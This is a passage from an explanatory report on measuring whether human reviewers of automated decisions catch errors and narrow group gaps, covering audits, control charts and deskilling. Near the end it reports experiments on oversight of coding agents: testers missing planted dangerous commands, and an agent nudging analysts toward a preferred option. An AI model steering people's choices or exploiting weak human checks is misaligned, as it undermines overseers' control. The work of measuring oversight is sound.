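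A random audit of cases in each group tests the objection more directly, because auditors check whether each person was entitled. In the worked example, if every decision had been correct, 120 people in group X and 180 in group Y would have been refused, a gap of 6 percentage points. The final gap was 11.7 points, so about half of it reflects real differences in entitlement and the rest comes from errors.

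The audit has to include grants as well, because an audit of refusals alone can't find claims that the system wrongly recommended granting. The example assumed that all the recommended grants were right. Suppose instead that the system recommended granting the claims of 60 people in group X who weren't entitled. Then 180 people in each group should have been refused, and the entire gap would come from errors, some of which favoured group X.

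Auditing about 150 refusals from each group would be just enough to distinguish the two error rates after review, 20% in group X and 33% in group Y. The agency should hide the claimant's group, the recommendation and the reviewer's decision from the auditors. Looking beyond the file also matters for fairness. If people in group Y more often work for cash and have no payslips, an auditor who reads only the file will confirm refusals that they would have found to be wrong by phoning the employer.

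Even a perfect audit only checks decisions against the agency's own rules. If a benefit requires two years of unbroken employment, and women more often take time out to care for children, the audit will find that the agency was right to refuse women more often. Reviewers cannot settle case by case whether the requirement is fair, so that question falls to whoever wrote it.

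## Evidence on whether human review narrows or widens group differences

The invented agency's reviewers widened the gap in refusal rates between groups X and Y from 10 to 12 percentage points. Supporters of human review hope it will narrow such gaps, because a system trained on past decisions can repeat their bias and a person who knows the case can correct some of it. Critics reply that reviewers have their own biases, and that the power to override lets them accept a harsh recommendation for one group and look for a way around it for another.

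Testing these views requires three figures: what the gap would be if the system decided alone, the gap when people decide without it, and the gap when people decide with it. As in the Dane County bail trial, the effect of review is separate from the effect of the system on people's decisions. A study can find that review narrows the system's gap even when people are deciding just as they did without the system.

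### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County supplies the best-known evidence that review narrows a gap. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the county's hotline workers investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than its risk score would have done alone. The county then told the researchers that they had used unsuitable data, partly because the numbers identifying individual children contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with the county's corrected data, which covered 35,697 children instead of 51,750. These are the shares of children investigated:

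| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The original analysis had put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it, so the main result still holds. The tool alone had also seemed more accurate than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but with the corrected data the workers were slightly more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate.

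The middle row of the table shows that the gap in workers' decisions was almost the same before the tool was introduced as after. By correcting the tool, workers kept its larger gap from affecting families, but their own decisions did not become much more even-handed.

The figures for the tool alone assume that the county would investigate every child in the tool's high-risk category, or about 59% of the Black and white children. Workers investigated about 47%, and a stricter cut-off might produce a smaller gap. The published counts allow a rough check. If the county investigated only the children whose scores carried the "mandatory" label, it would investigate about 27%, and the gap would be 11.7 points. The workers' rate lies between these two cut-offs, so at that rate the tool alone would probably have a gap between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still well above the workers' 7.1.

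A second weakness, harder to check, is that the researchers used scores recalculated after the technical fault described earlier, but workers sometimes saw the faulty ones. In some cases counted as disagreements with the tool, workers may therefore have been following the score they saw.

A smaller gap in investigation rates is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate could leave more of those children unprotected. To judge whether a smaller gap is fairer, researchers need to know what happened to the children afterwards.

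### A trial that measured harm

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) linked child-protection decisions to hospital records in a trial covering 4,681 children in an American county. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to predict whether a child would enter foster care.

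Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although that result was on the edge of statistical significance. Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had worse outcomes than others when teams had no score. The estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller when teams had it, but those reductions could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong statistical evidence for them because of an error in using the statistical software, according to the February 2026 version.

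Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Among children with below-average risk scores, the gap was 60 points. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23. A rate based on 23 children has a margin of error of up to 20 points either way, and more if some are siblings, so the true gap among low-scoring children without the score could be much smaller than 60 points.

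In this case the tool seems to have corrected people's decisions. It is less certain that people also corrected the tool's recommendations, because the trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone. The law requires some investigations whatever the score. In place of such a group, Grimon and Mills ranked the children whose teams had no score and assumed that using the tool alone would lead to investigations of the top 30%. This keeps the number of investigations the same, which avoids the main problem with the Allegheny comparison.

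On that assumption, relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated unaided. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller for teams with the score than they would have been with the tool alone, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Investigating more Hispanic and low-income children would apparently not have protected them better, which suggests that greater need didn't justify the tool's larger gaps.

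The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children hardly more often than low-scoring ones, whether or not they had it. The score summarised a family's history, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported. When they had the score, they paid more attention in their notes to who had custody and to all the children in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the effort of piecing together the history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

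### When Kentucky's judges got a recommendation

The main evidence that discretion can widen a gap comes from Kentucky's bail system, which McKay (2025) describes in *Who decides*. Judges learned whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but judges could still require it. Shortly before the change, about 90% of cases fell into those two categories.

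The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reported that the median judge released only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommended default about two-thirds of the time.

Albright found that the recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same risk score. It raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the change, judges released 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants this way. The gap then grew from 1.4 to 9.3 points. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been only 3.3 points, and it would have remained because Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average.

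Both groups benefited from the recommendation, so withdrawing it would have closed most of the gap by making more people of both races pay for their release.

Judges appear to interpret the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2019 study found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. The researcher Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

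Albright's analysis suggests instead that the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came mainly from differences between judges. Allowing each judge to respond differently to the recommendation removed about three-quarters of the racial difference, and the remainder could be chance. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation in general. Albright suggests that it protected them less from political blame in racially mixed places, where they might lose more votes if a released defendant committed a new crime. But the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county was rural, so other differences between places may explain it.

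The same thing could happen at the invented agency. Its reviewers overrode 25% of the refusals recommended for group X and 10% of those for group Y. Suppose the cases came from two offices:

| | Group X: refusals recommended | Group X: overrides | Group Y: refusals recommended | Group Y: overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 160 | 48 (30%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Office B | 40 | 2 (5%) | 240 | 12 (5%) |
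| Both | 200 | 50 (25%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |

Each office treats the two groups alike, but most of group Y's claims go to office B, which rarely overrides anything. This harms group Y just as biased reviewers would, but training reviewers to recognise prejudice wouldn't fix it. The agency would need to find out why office B overrides so little. It can distinguish this cause from reviewer bias by calculating the gap between the groups within each office, and within each reviewer's cases if there are enough of them.

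The Kentucky result now calls for some caution because Albright's April 2025 version of the paper focuses on how recommendations affect judges and doesn't mention race in its abstract or conclusion. The omission doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong, but the evidence would be stronger if a later analysis had confirmed it.

### Experiments on how people use a score

In an experiment, researchers can present the same defendants with and without a risk score, which separates the score's influence from differences between places. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people recruited online to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each person judged 25 real cases, giving 13,850 estimates in total. About half the participants also saw a risk score.

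For each defendant, Green and Chen measured the score's influence as:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If people estimate a 30% risk without the score and the score is 50%, the gap is 20 points. If people who see the score estimate 42%, they have moved 12 points towards it, so its influence is 12 / 20 = 0.6. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

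When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants, at about 0.6. When the score was higher, it influenced people more if the defendant was Black (0.68) than if the defendant was white (0.54). Higher scores raised people's estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that could be due to chance.

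Green and Chen also looked at how often people departed from the score. They matched it equally often for both races, but otherwise tended to go in opposite directions:

| Estimate compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Race did not significantly predict these departures once the researchers accounted for other facts about the case. People tended to go above the score when a defendant had previous arrests, convictions or missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. But the score already included these, so people were counting them twice.

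A benefits reviewer could make the same mistake. If the system already treats gaps in a claimant's work history as a warning sign, a reviewer who marks the claimant down again for those gaps will further disadvantage groups that tend to have more of them, even without knowing the claimant's group. It would probably help if each recommendation came with a list of the facts the system has already used, though Green and Chen didn't test this.

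Showing people the score still made their estimates more accurate. The share of defendants wrongly rated as likely to miss court or be rearrested fell from 17.7% to 14.8%, with similar relative improvements for both races. The share was lower for the score alone, at 10.1%. Participants knew the five facts that the score used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had little chance to add anything useful. They were also not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed.

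Results from other experiments are mixed. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that risk scores led to more bias and more caution in experiments on bail and lending. But *Do I Look Like a Criminal* (2020) notes that an earlier study comparing people with an algorithm found no effect of the defendant's race on people's predictions.

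Evidence from working judges is also mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges who departed from a risk tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. They also cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, though few of the studies were high quality. The Dane County bail trial found no significant effect on errors, regardless of race or gender.

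### Hiring, lending and benefit fraud

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people who work in hiring and lending in Italy and Germany did not reliably stop a system from discriminating, despite their professional experience. One possible reason, as with the hiring system discussed earlier, is that reviewers can't see a pattern of discrimination in a single application.

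Government departments sometimes present a human decision as the safeguard against a biased model. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has analysed the fairness of a model that flags possible benefit fraud, and staff make the final decision. Analysing whom a model flags can reveal a problem with the model, but not whether staff correct it. To find that out, the department would need separate figures for each stage, as in the benefits agency's tables.

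Suppose a fraud model flags 50 honest claimants in one group and 150 in an equally large second group, and staff clear 90% of them in both. Five honest people in the first group and 15 in the second still face a finding of fraud. Staff have cleared most of the honest people, at the same rate in both groups, but those in the second group are still three times as likely to be wrongly accused. If payments stop during an investigation, the people staff clear are also harmed, and three times as many of them are in the second group. The department could reduce that harm only by improving the model or by continuing to pay people while it checks.

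### When review narrows a gap

The studies differ in many ways, so any explanation of their results is an inference. It helps to compare three gaps between groups: the gap in reviewers' unaided decisions, the gap the system would produce alone, and the gap when reviewers use the system. If reviewers balanced their own judgement against the system's, the third gap would fall between the first two. In Allegheny it was close to the workers' earlier gap, which suggests that the tool changed their decisions little overall. In Kentucky it was larger than the other two, because some judges followed the recommendation much more than others.

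Reviewers can narrow the system's gap between groups only if they have the discretion to override its decisions. Discretion doesn't guarantee a narrower gap, though. In Kentucky, the gap grew even though judges had plenty of discretion.

Extra information seems to help if reviewers use it well. The child-protection workers knew about the current allegation, which the score in the randomised trial left out, whereas Green and Chen's participants had almost no extra information. But Kentucky's judges also knew about the alleged offence, so having more information than the system doesn't ensure a fairer result. In the study of 62 bail judges described earlier, the 10% whose overrides improved on the algorithm's accuracy also improved on its fairness, and they seem to have been better at using information the algorithm lacked.

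The effect of overrides on group differences also depends on whether they make decisions more lenient or harsher. Allegheny's workers investigated Black children at a rate 17.7 percentage points lower than the tool alone would have, and white children at a rate 6.9 points lower. Their overrides mostly spared families an investigation, and the group that the tool rated as higher risk benefited most. In Kentucky, judges' overrides mostly replaced a lenient recommendation with a harsher decision. People who fear blame for leniency may do this more often for a group they think the public sees as dangerous.

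Overrides that turn refusals into approvals can narrow the gap between two groups' refusal rates while still favouring the group that was already better off, so a narrower gap doesn't show that reviewers treat both groups equally well. For example, an agency's system might recommend refusing 200 of 1,000 people in group X and 300 of 1,000 in group Y, a gap of 10 percentage points. If reviewers override 50 refusals in each group, the gap stays at 10 points, although they have overridden 25% of group X's refusals and only 16.7% of group Y's. If they override 60 of group Y's refusals instead, and still 50 of group X's, the gap narrows to 9 points, but group Y's override rate is only 20%, still below group X's 25%. The ratio of group Y's refusal rate to group X's also rises, from 1.5 before review to 1.6 after it.

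Showing reviewers how their decisions turned out for each group might help them notice that they override less often for one group. The studies by Grimon and Mills, by Albright, and by Green and Chen (the bail experiment) didn't test this kind of feedback; they examined what happened when people received a score or recommendation.

The agency can find out which explanation fits its reviewers by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of claims, with the precautions described earlier. With about 1,000 claims from each group, it could measure the gap in refusal rates to within roughly 3.5 points. When reviewers see the recommendation, their refusal rates for the two groups differ by 12 points. If the gap without it is only 5 points, seeing the recommendation probably makes their decisions less equal, and the agency should change what it shows them or when. If the gap is still about 12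 points, hiding the recommendation won't help, and the agency should look at how reviewers judge the claims.

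## Following the indicators over time

Suppose the agency changes its review screen in March, and in April the override rate falls from 5% to 4%. The new screen may have made reviewers more passive, but the fall could also be due to an update to the automated system, a shift in the case mix (the make-up of the cases arriving in a period), or a change in how the software counts overrides.

| What changed | Example | Missed errors | How to recognise it |
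|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | They catch 30% of errors instead of 40% | 700 | They also catch fewer planted errors |
| System | An update cuts its errors from 1,000 to 750 | 450 | Random audits find fewer errors from the date of the update |
| Case mix | A rush of simple claims cuts errors to 750 | 450 | The share of each claim type moves, but the rates within each type don't |
| Recording rules | The software stops counting 100 overrides that supervisors enter | 600 | The fall disappears when staff recalculate under the old rule |

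The override rate is about 4% in every row, but it is a bad sign in the first row, a good sign in the next two and uninformative in the last.

Planted cases make it easier to tell whether a change in the indicators comes from the reviewers, because the agency controls how hard the cases are. It could prepare a fixed pool of 600 wrong recommendations, draw 100 at random each month, and give each reviewer only cases they haven't seen. If reviewers then miss more of the errors, it isn't because the errors have become harder, but there may be another cause besides the reviewers, such as a rush of claims that leaves less time for each.

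A fixed pool of planted cases doesn't measure how well reviewers catch new kinds of error. If an update makes the system misread a new tax form, reviewers may miss nearly all of the resulting errors while their score on the old planted cases stays at 40%. The agency should build a second set of planted cases from the new kinds of error found in its random audits. It should report results on that set separately, because adding the new cases to the old pool would change the pool's difficulty.

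Every chart should also mark the dates of model updates, new rules, new staff and changes to the screen. When two changes happen on the same day, nobody can separate their effects afterwards. The agency can avoid this by introducing an update in one office in March and in the other in June. When it changes a recording rule, it should calculate the indicator under both the old and new rules for at least three months. Without that overlap, readers can't tell whether a rate really fell, which is the problem with the insurance overturn rates for 2024 and 2025.

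### Adjusting for the mix of cases and staff

Suppose the agency's audits show that reviewers catch 50% of errors about earnings and 30% of errors about disability. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the overall detection rate is 40%. If disability errors grow to 80% of the total, the overall rate falls to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%, even though reviewers are as good as before at catching each kind.

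The remedy is to give each type the same weight every month:

adjusted rate = sum over types of (type's share in the baseline period × this month's rate for that type)

Here the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30%, which is still 40%. The agency should also publish the unadjusted rate, because claimants are affected by the errors that reviewers actually miss.

The same calculation works for changes in who does the reviewing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who examined patients' bowels before, during and after a period with AI software that marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall). The seven less experienced doctors seem to have learned something, since they found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software and in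 36.3% after they stopped using it.

But the two doctors with the highest polyp detection rates did 244 of the 476 later examinations, while the three with the lowest did only 56 between them. If each doctor had done the same share of the work as at the start, the later rate would have been 30.1%, slightly below the original 31.9%. That estimate is rough because it relies on doctors with as few as 14 later examinations. Still, Pedersen and colleagues also found no significant change once they adjusted for differences between doctors in their model.

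### The control chart

Even when nothing has changed, reviewers with a detection rate of 40% won't catch exactly 40 of 100 planted errors every month. A control chart plots the monthly result with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The usual limits lie three standard deviations ("three sigma") from the baseline:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 40% and n = 100, the limits are about 25% and 55%, so the alarm goes off if reviewers catch 25 or fewer, or 55 or more. If their true rate stays at 40%, a false alarm will occur about once every 30 years.

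These wide limits make the chart slow to signal a decline. If the detection rate falls to 30%, there is only a 16% chance in any one month that reviewers will catch 25 or fewer and trigger the alarm, so the alarm takes about six months on average. By then reviewers will have missed about 600 more real errors than they would have at the old rate. There is a one in eight chance of no alarm within a year.

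Narrowing the chart's limits to two standard deviations would reveal the fall in about two months, but it would also cause a false alarm roughly every 19 months. Planting 400 errors a month would usually reveal the fall in the first month, but so many planted errors might make reviewers more watchful.

All this applies to the team as a whole, because with 20 reviewers, each sees only five planted errors a month, far too few for individual charts.

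### The cumulative sum chart

The control chart looks at each month alone, so it ignores a run of results that are all slightly low. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + k − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the number of planted errors that reviewers caught this month, and Sₜ₋₁ is last month's total. The reference value k usually lies halfway between the baseline and the level the agency wants to detect, so for a fall from 40 to 30 it is 35. Good months reduce the total, but never below zero, so a reviewer team can't build up credit. Suppose the agency sets the alarm at 12:

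| Month | Caught (x) | 35 − x | Total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 13 (alarm) |

No month came near the control chart's lower limit of 25, but the total passed 12 in month 5. The total was last at zero in month 2, so the agency should look first at what changed around month 3.

With these settings, this chart takes about three months on average to detect a fall to 30%, half as long as the control chart, and gives a false alarm only about once in 50 years. It is much worse at detecting falls smaller than the one it was designed for, and would take more than three years on average to detect a fall to 37%.

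Both charts depend on an accurate baseline. If the true rate had always been 36% but the agency had recorded it as 40%, the cumulative sum would produce an alarm about every two years even though the reviewers had not changed. A baseline from 300 planted errors could easily be off by those 4 points, so it is better to use a full year's 1,200, which gives a margin of error of less than 3 points.

### Why the override rate looks more precise

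With 10,000 cases a month, the limits for a 5% override rate are narrow, from 4.35% to 5.65%. If reviewers' detection rate fell to 30% and nothing else changed, the override rate would drop to 4% and almost certainly trigger an alarm in the first month, sooner than on either of the other charts.

The same alarm would go off if the system improved, and it could fail to go off if the system got worse while reviewers caught a smaller share of its errors. For example, if reviewers' detection rate fell from 40% to 30% while the system's errors rose from 1,000 to 1,333, they would still catch 400. The override rate would stay at about 5%, but missed errors would rise from 600 to 933.

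The narrow limits are also valid only if chance alone moves the rate. But the case mix varies from month to month, and with so many cases, even harmless variation can push the rate outside the limits. The agency can set wider limits based on how much its past monthly rates varied. It should then treat an alarm as a reason to examine the planted cases and the change log, not as a finding about reviewers.

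### Outcomes that arrive late

Appeals against January's refusals may still be coming in during the summer. If the agency counts appeals by the month it decides them, clearing a backlog in June will look like a rise in bad decisions. The agency should instead group appeals by the month of the original refusal. Statisticians call each group a cohort.

The next table shows the share of each month's refusals that appeals have reversed so far, as the agency might see it the following January.

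| Month of refusal | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| May | 2.1% | 4.0% | Not yet known |
| September | 2.9% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Three months after the decisions, 2.9% of September's refusals had been successfully appealed, compared with 2.0% of January's. With 3,460 refusals in each month, the difference of 0.9 points has a margin of error of about 0.7, so it is probably not due to chance. Comparing the latest figure for each month would wrongly suggest a large improvement, because January's has risen to 5.5% with the extra time for appeals.

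September's higher figure may reflect more wrong refusals, more frequent appeals, or faster answers to them. Comparing the cohorts' appeal rates and waiting times at the same age helps to separate these explanations. Overturn rates also need to be compared at the same age, because an appeal body may settle the obvious mistakes first, which would make every young cohort's rate misleadingly high.

### False alarms from watching everything

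An agency that follows five indicators for 20 groups has 100 charts. It should expect about three false alarms a year with three-sigma limits, but about five a month with the usual 95% range. At that rate, its managers will soon ignore all the alarms.

One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the agency checks whether the detection rate has changed in each of 20 groups and will accept one false alarm in ten:

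1. For each group, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a change at least that large if only chance were at work.
2. It ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest.
3. It compares the smallest with 10% / 20 = 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5%, and so on.
4. It finds the last p-value in the ranking that is no higher than its threshold, and investigates that group and every group ranked before it.

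If the five smallest are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2%, 3% and 4.5%, and the rest are above 10%, the agency investigates three groups instead of the five it would have investigated under the usual 5% cut-off.

The procedure makes real harm to a small group harder to detect, because a small group's p-values are rarely very low. The agency can reduce this problem by pooling several months of data for small groups and by reading each of their complaints and successful appeals.

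### When doctors work without the AI again

These methods matter partly because reviewers change after training. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with unaided ones from the three months after.

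The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

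This measure is the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma. Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so the measure could fall because doctors missed more adenomas or because fewer patients had one. There are reasons to suspect that the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the software's arrival, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than they had found unaided before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues take this as support for a decline in the doctors, but fewer adenomas among the later patients would have had the same effect. However, more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this counts against that explanation.

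Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or haste might explain the fall in detection. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study lacked withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. A benefits agency would have the same gap if it lacked data on how long reviewers spent on cases. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

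The Norwegian trial found no comparable loss. Its six experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, but its margin of error is narrow enough to make a fall as large as Poland's unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors still used the software on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any decline may therefore be temporary.

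A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal". But the study ran for three years, and doctors might have improved anyway in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

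Temporary loss of attention now seems more plausible than lasting loss of skill, but neither is established. In their reply to letters about the study, the Polish researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. Worry about skill loss is much stronger than the evidence for it. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

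One of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), notes that doctors who leave the search for polyps to software may be putting their effort into other parts of the job, which is harmless unless the software fails and nobody can take over. The letter recommends auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. A benefits agency can do both with test cases that hide the system's recommendation. It needs to collect the first results before the system is introduced, because it can't reconstruct that baseline later.

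### Attention within a working session

Reviewers' performance can also change within a single session. Research on vigilance since the 1940s has found that the longer people watch for rare signals, the more they miss. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks have begun to worry about a related problem, that usually reliable systems encourage carelessness among their staff.

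A recent experiment used planted cases to measure how often people catch dangerous requests at different points in a session. It tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and can ask for permission before it acts. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

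Testers knew they were in a test environment, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is large enough for any agency to look for the same pattern among its own reviewers. The agency can record how many cases a reviewer had already decided that day when each planted error appeared. Six months would provide 600 planted errors, enough to compare the first and last quarters of the day to within about 11 percentage points. If reviewers do much worse late in the day, shorter sessions may help more than training.

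### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

The way people oversee coding agents can also change with experience. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anyone who measured oversight by counting approvals would conclude that experienced users had become careless.

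Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a message.) Anthropic concludes that users moved from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and intervening when needed.

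This explanation is reasonable, but it is not the only one. When Anthropic collected these figures, the agent asked for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. People who dislike the tool probably stop long before their 750th session, so the later figures describe a different group of users. The trend in interruptions also depends on the unit of measurement. If experienced users set longer tasks, with 30 actions per turn instead of 10, their interruptions would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 per 100 actions.

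How often users reject a request seems to depend heavily on what they are asked to approve. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, because a user who considers the plan carefully and then lets the routine steps run may exercise more control than one who clicks "approve" 200 times.

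More interruptions don't prove better oversight either. Like overrides, they may be right or wrong, and someone who intervenes often may still follow the system on the decisions that matter. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen option on questions with more than one reasonable answer. They chose that option 86% of the time.

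A benefits agency can't fully copy the coders' strategy, because a programmer can often undo what an agent has done, but the agency can't undo the harm to a family that has missed its rent. The agency could let its system grant simple claims without individual approval and use the time saved to review refusals before they take effect. The number of individual approvals would fall, and the agency would need to count wrongful refusals through audits to tell whether oversight had improved.

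### A workable schedule

How often to check an indicator depends on how quickly it can show a real change. If it is slow to show one, the differences between weekly readings are only noise.

| When | What to read | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Review time, opening rate and override rate, each by direction of the recommendation | Broken software, unread files, sudden pressure of work |
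| Monthly | Results on 100 planted errors and 100 planted correct recommendations; the mix of claims; appeals by month of refusal | A fall in reviewers' detection rate; changes in the cases |
| Quarterly | Blind second reviews, a re-examined sample of overrides, unaided test cases, and differences between groups | Missed errors, net benefit, loss of skill, unequal review |
| After each system change | The system's error rate and the detection rate, both measured afresh | New kinds of error; reviewers who trust the new version too much or too little |

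The weekly figures can be reviewed without a meeting. Gaube and colleagues suggest automated warnings for measures that fall outside set limits, and a supervisor can look into those the same day. If the opening rate for refusals drops from 95% to 60% in a week, there is no reason to wait for the planted cases before investigating.

The quarterly work takes the most time. If a blind second review takes 20 minutes, 300 of them take 100 hours. Full investigations take too long to do 300 a quarter, but the agency could do 25 a month, which would take about 75 hours, and report the total for the past 12 months. It should not draw strong conclusions from a single quarter, because an error rate of 6% estimated from 75 investigations would be accurate only to within about 5 percentage points.

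When an alarm goes off, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. An analyst can check for a new recording rule in an hour and recalculate the rate for a constant case mix in an afternoon. Finding out whether the system has changed requires a new batch of reference decisions. Managers should ask reviewers what they are doing differently only after these checks, but they should correct any harmful decisions they find in the meantime.

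The agency needs to prepare for a system change before launch. It can run the new version on last month's claims, without affecting any decisions, and have someone examine every case in which the old and new recommendations differ. For the first three months after launch, it should keep using the old pool of planted cases, so that the chart remains comparable with earlier months, and double the number of blind second reviews. If the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, those reviews will supply examples for the next set of planted cases.

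## Who must report these indicators, and what happens when rewards depend on them

Most rules require organisations to appoint reviewers and monitor their systems, but let them decide what to measure. A few require published figures, and one American pilot programme pays companies according to how many requests they turn down.

### Legal duties and official advice

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding on public benefits or screening job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't set a minimum detection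 rate for reviewers or require anyone to publish their detection rates.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring. An organisation should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original date.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is much more specific, but it is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance. It recommends that they:

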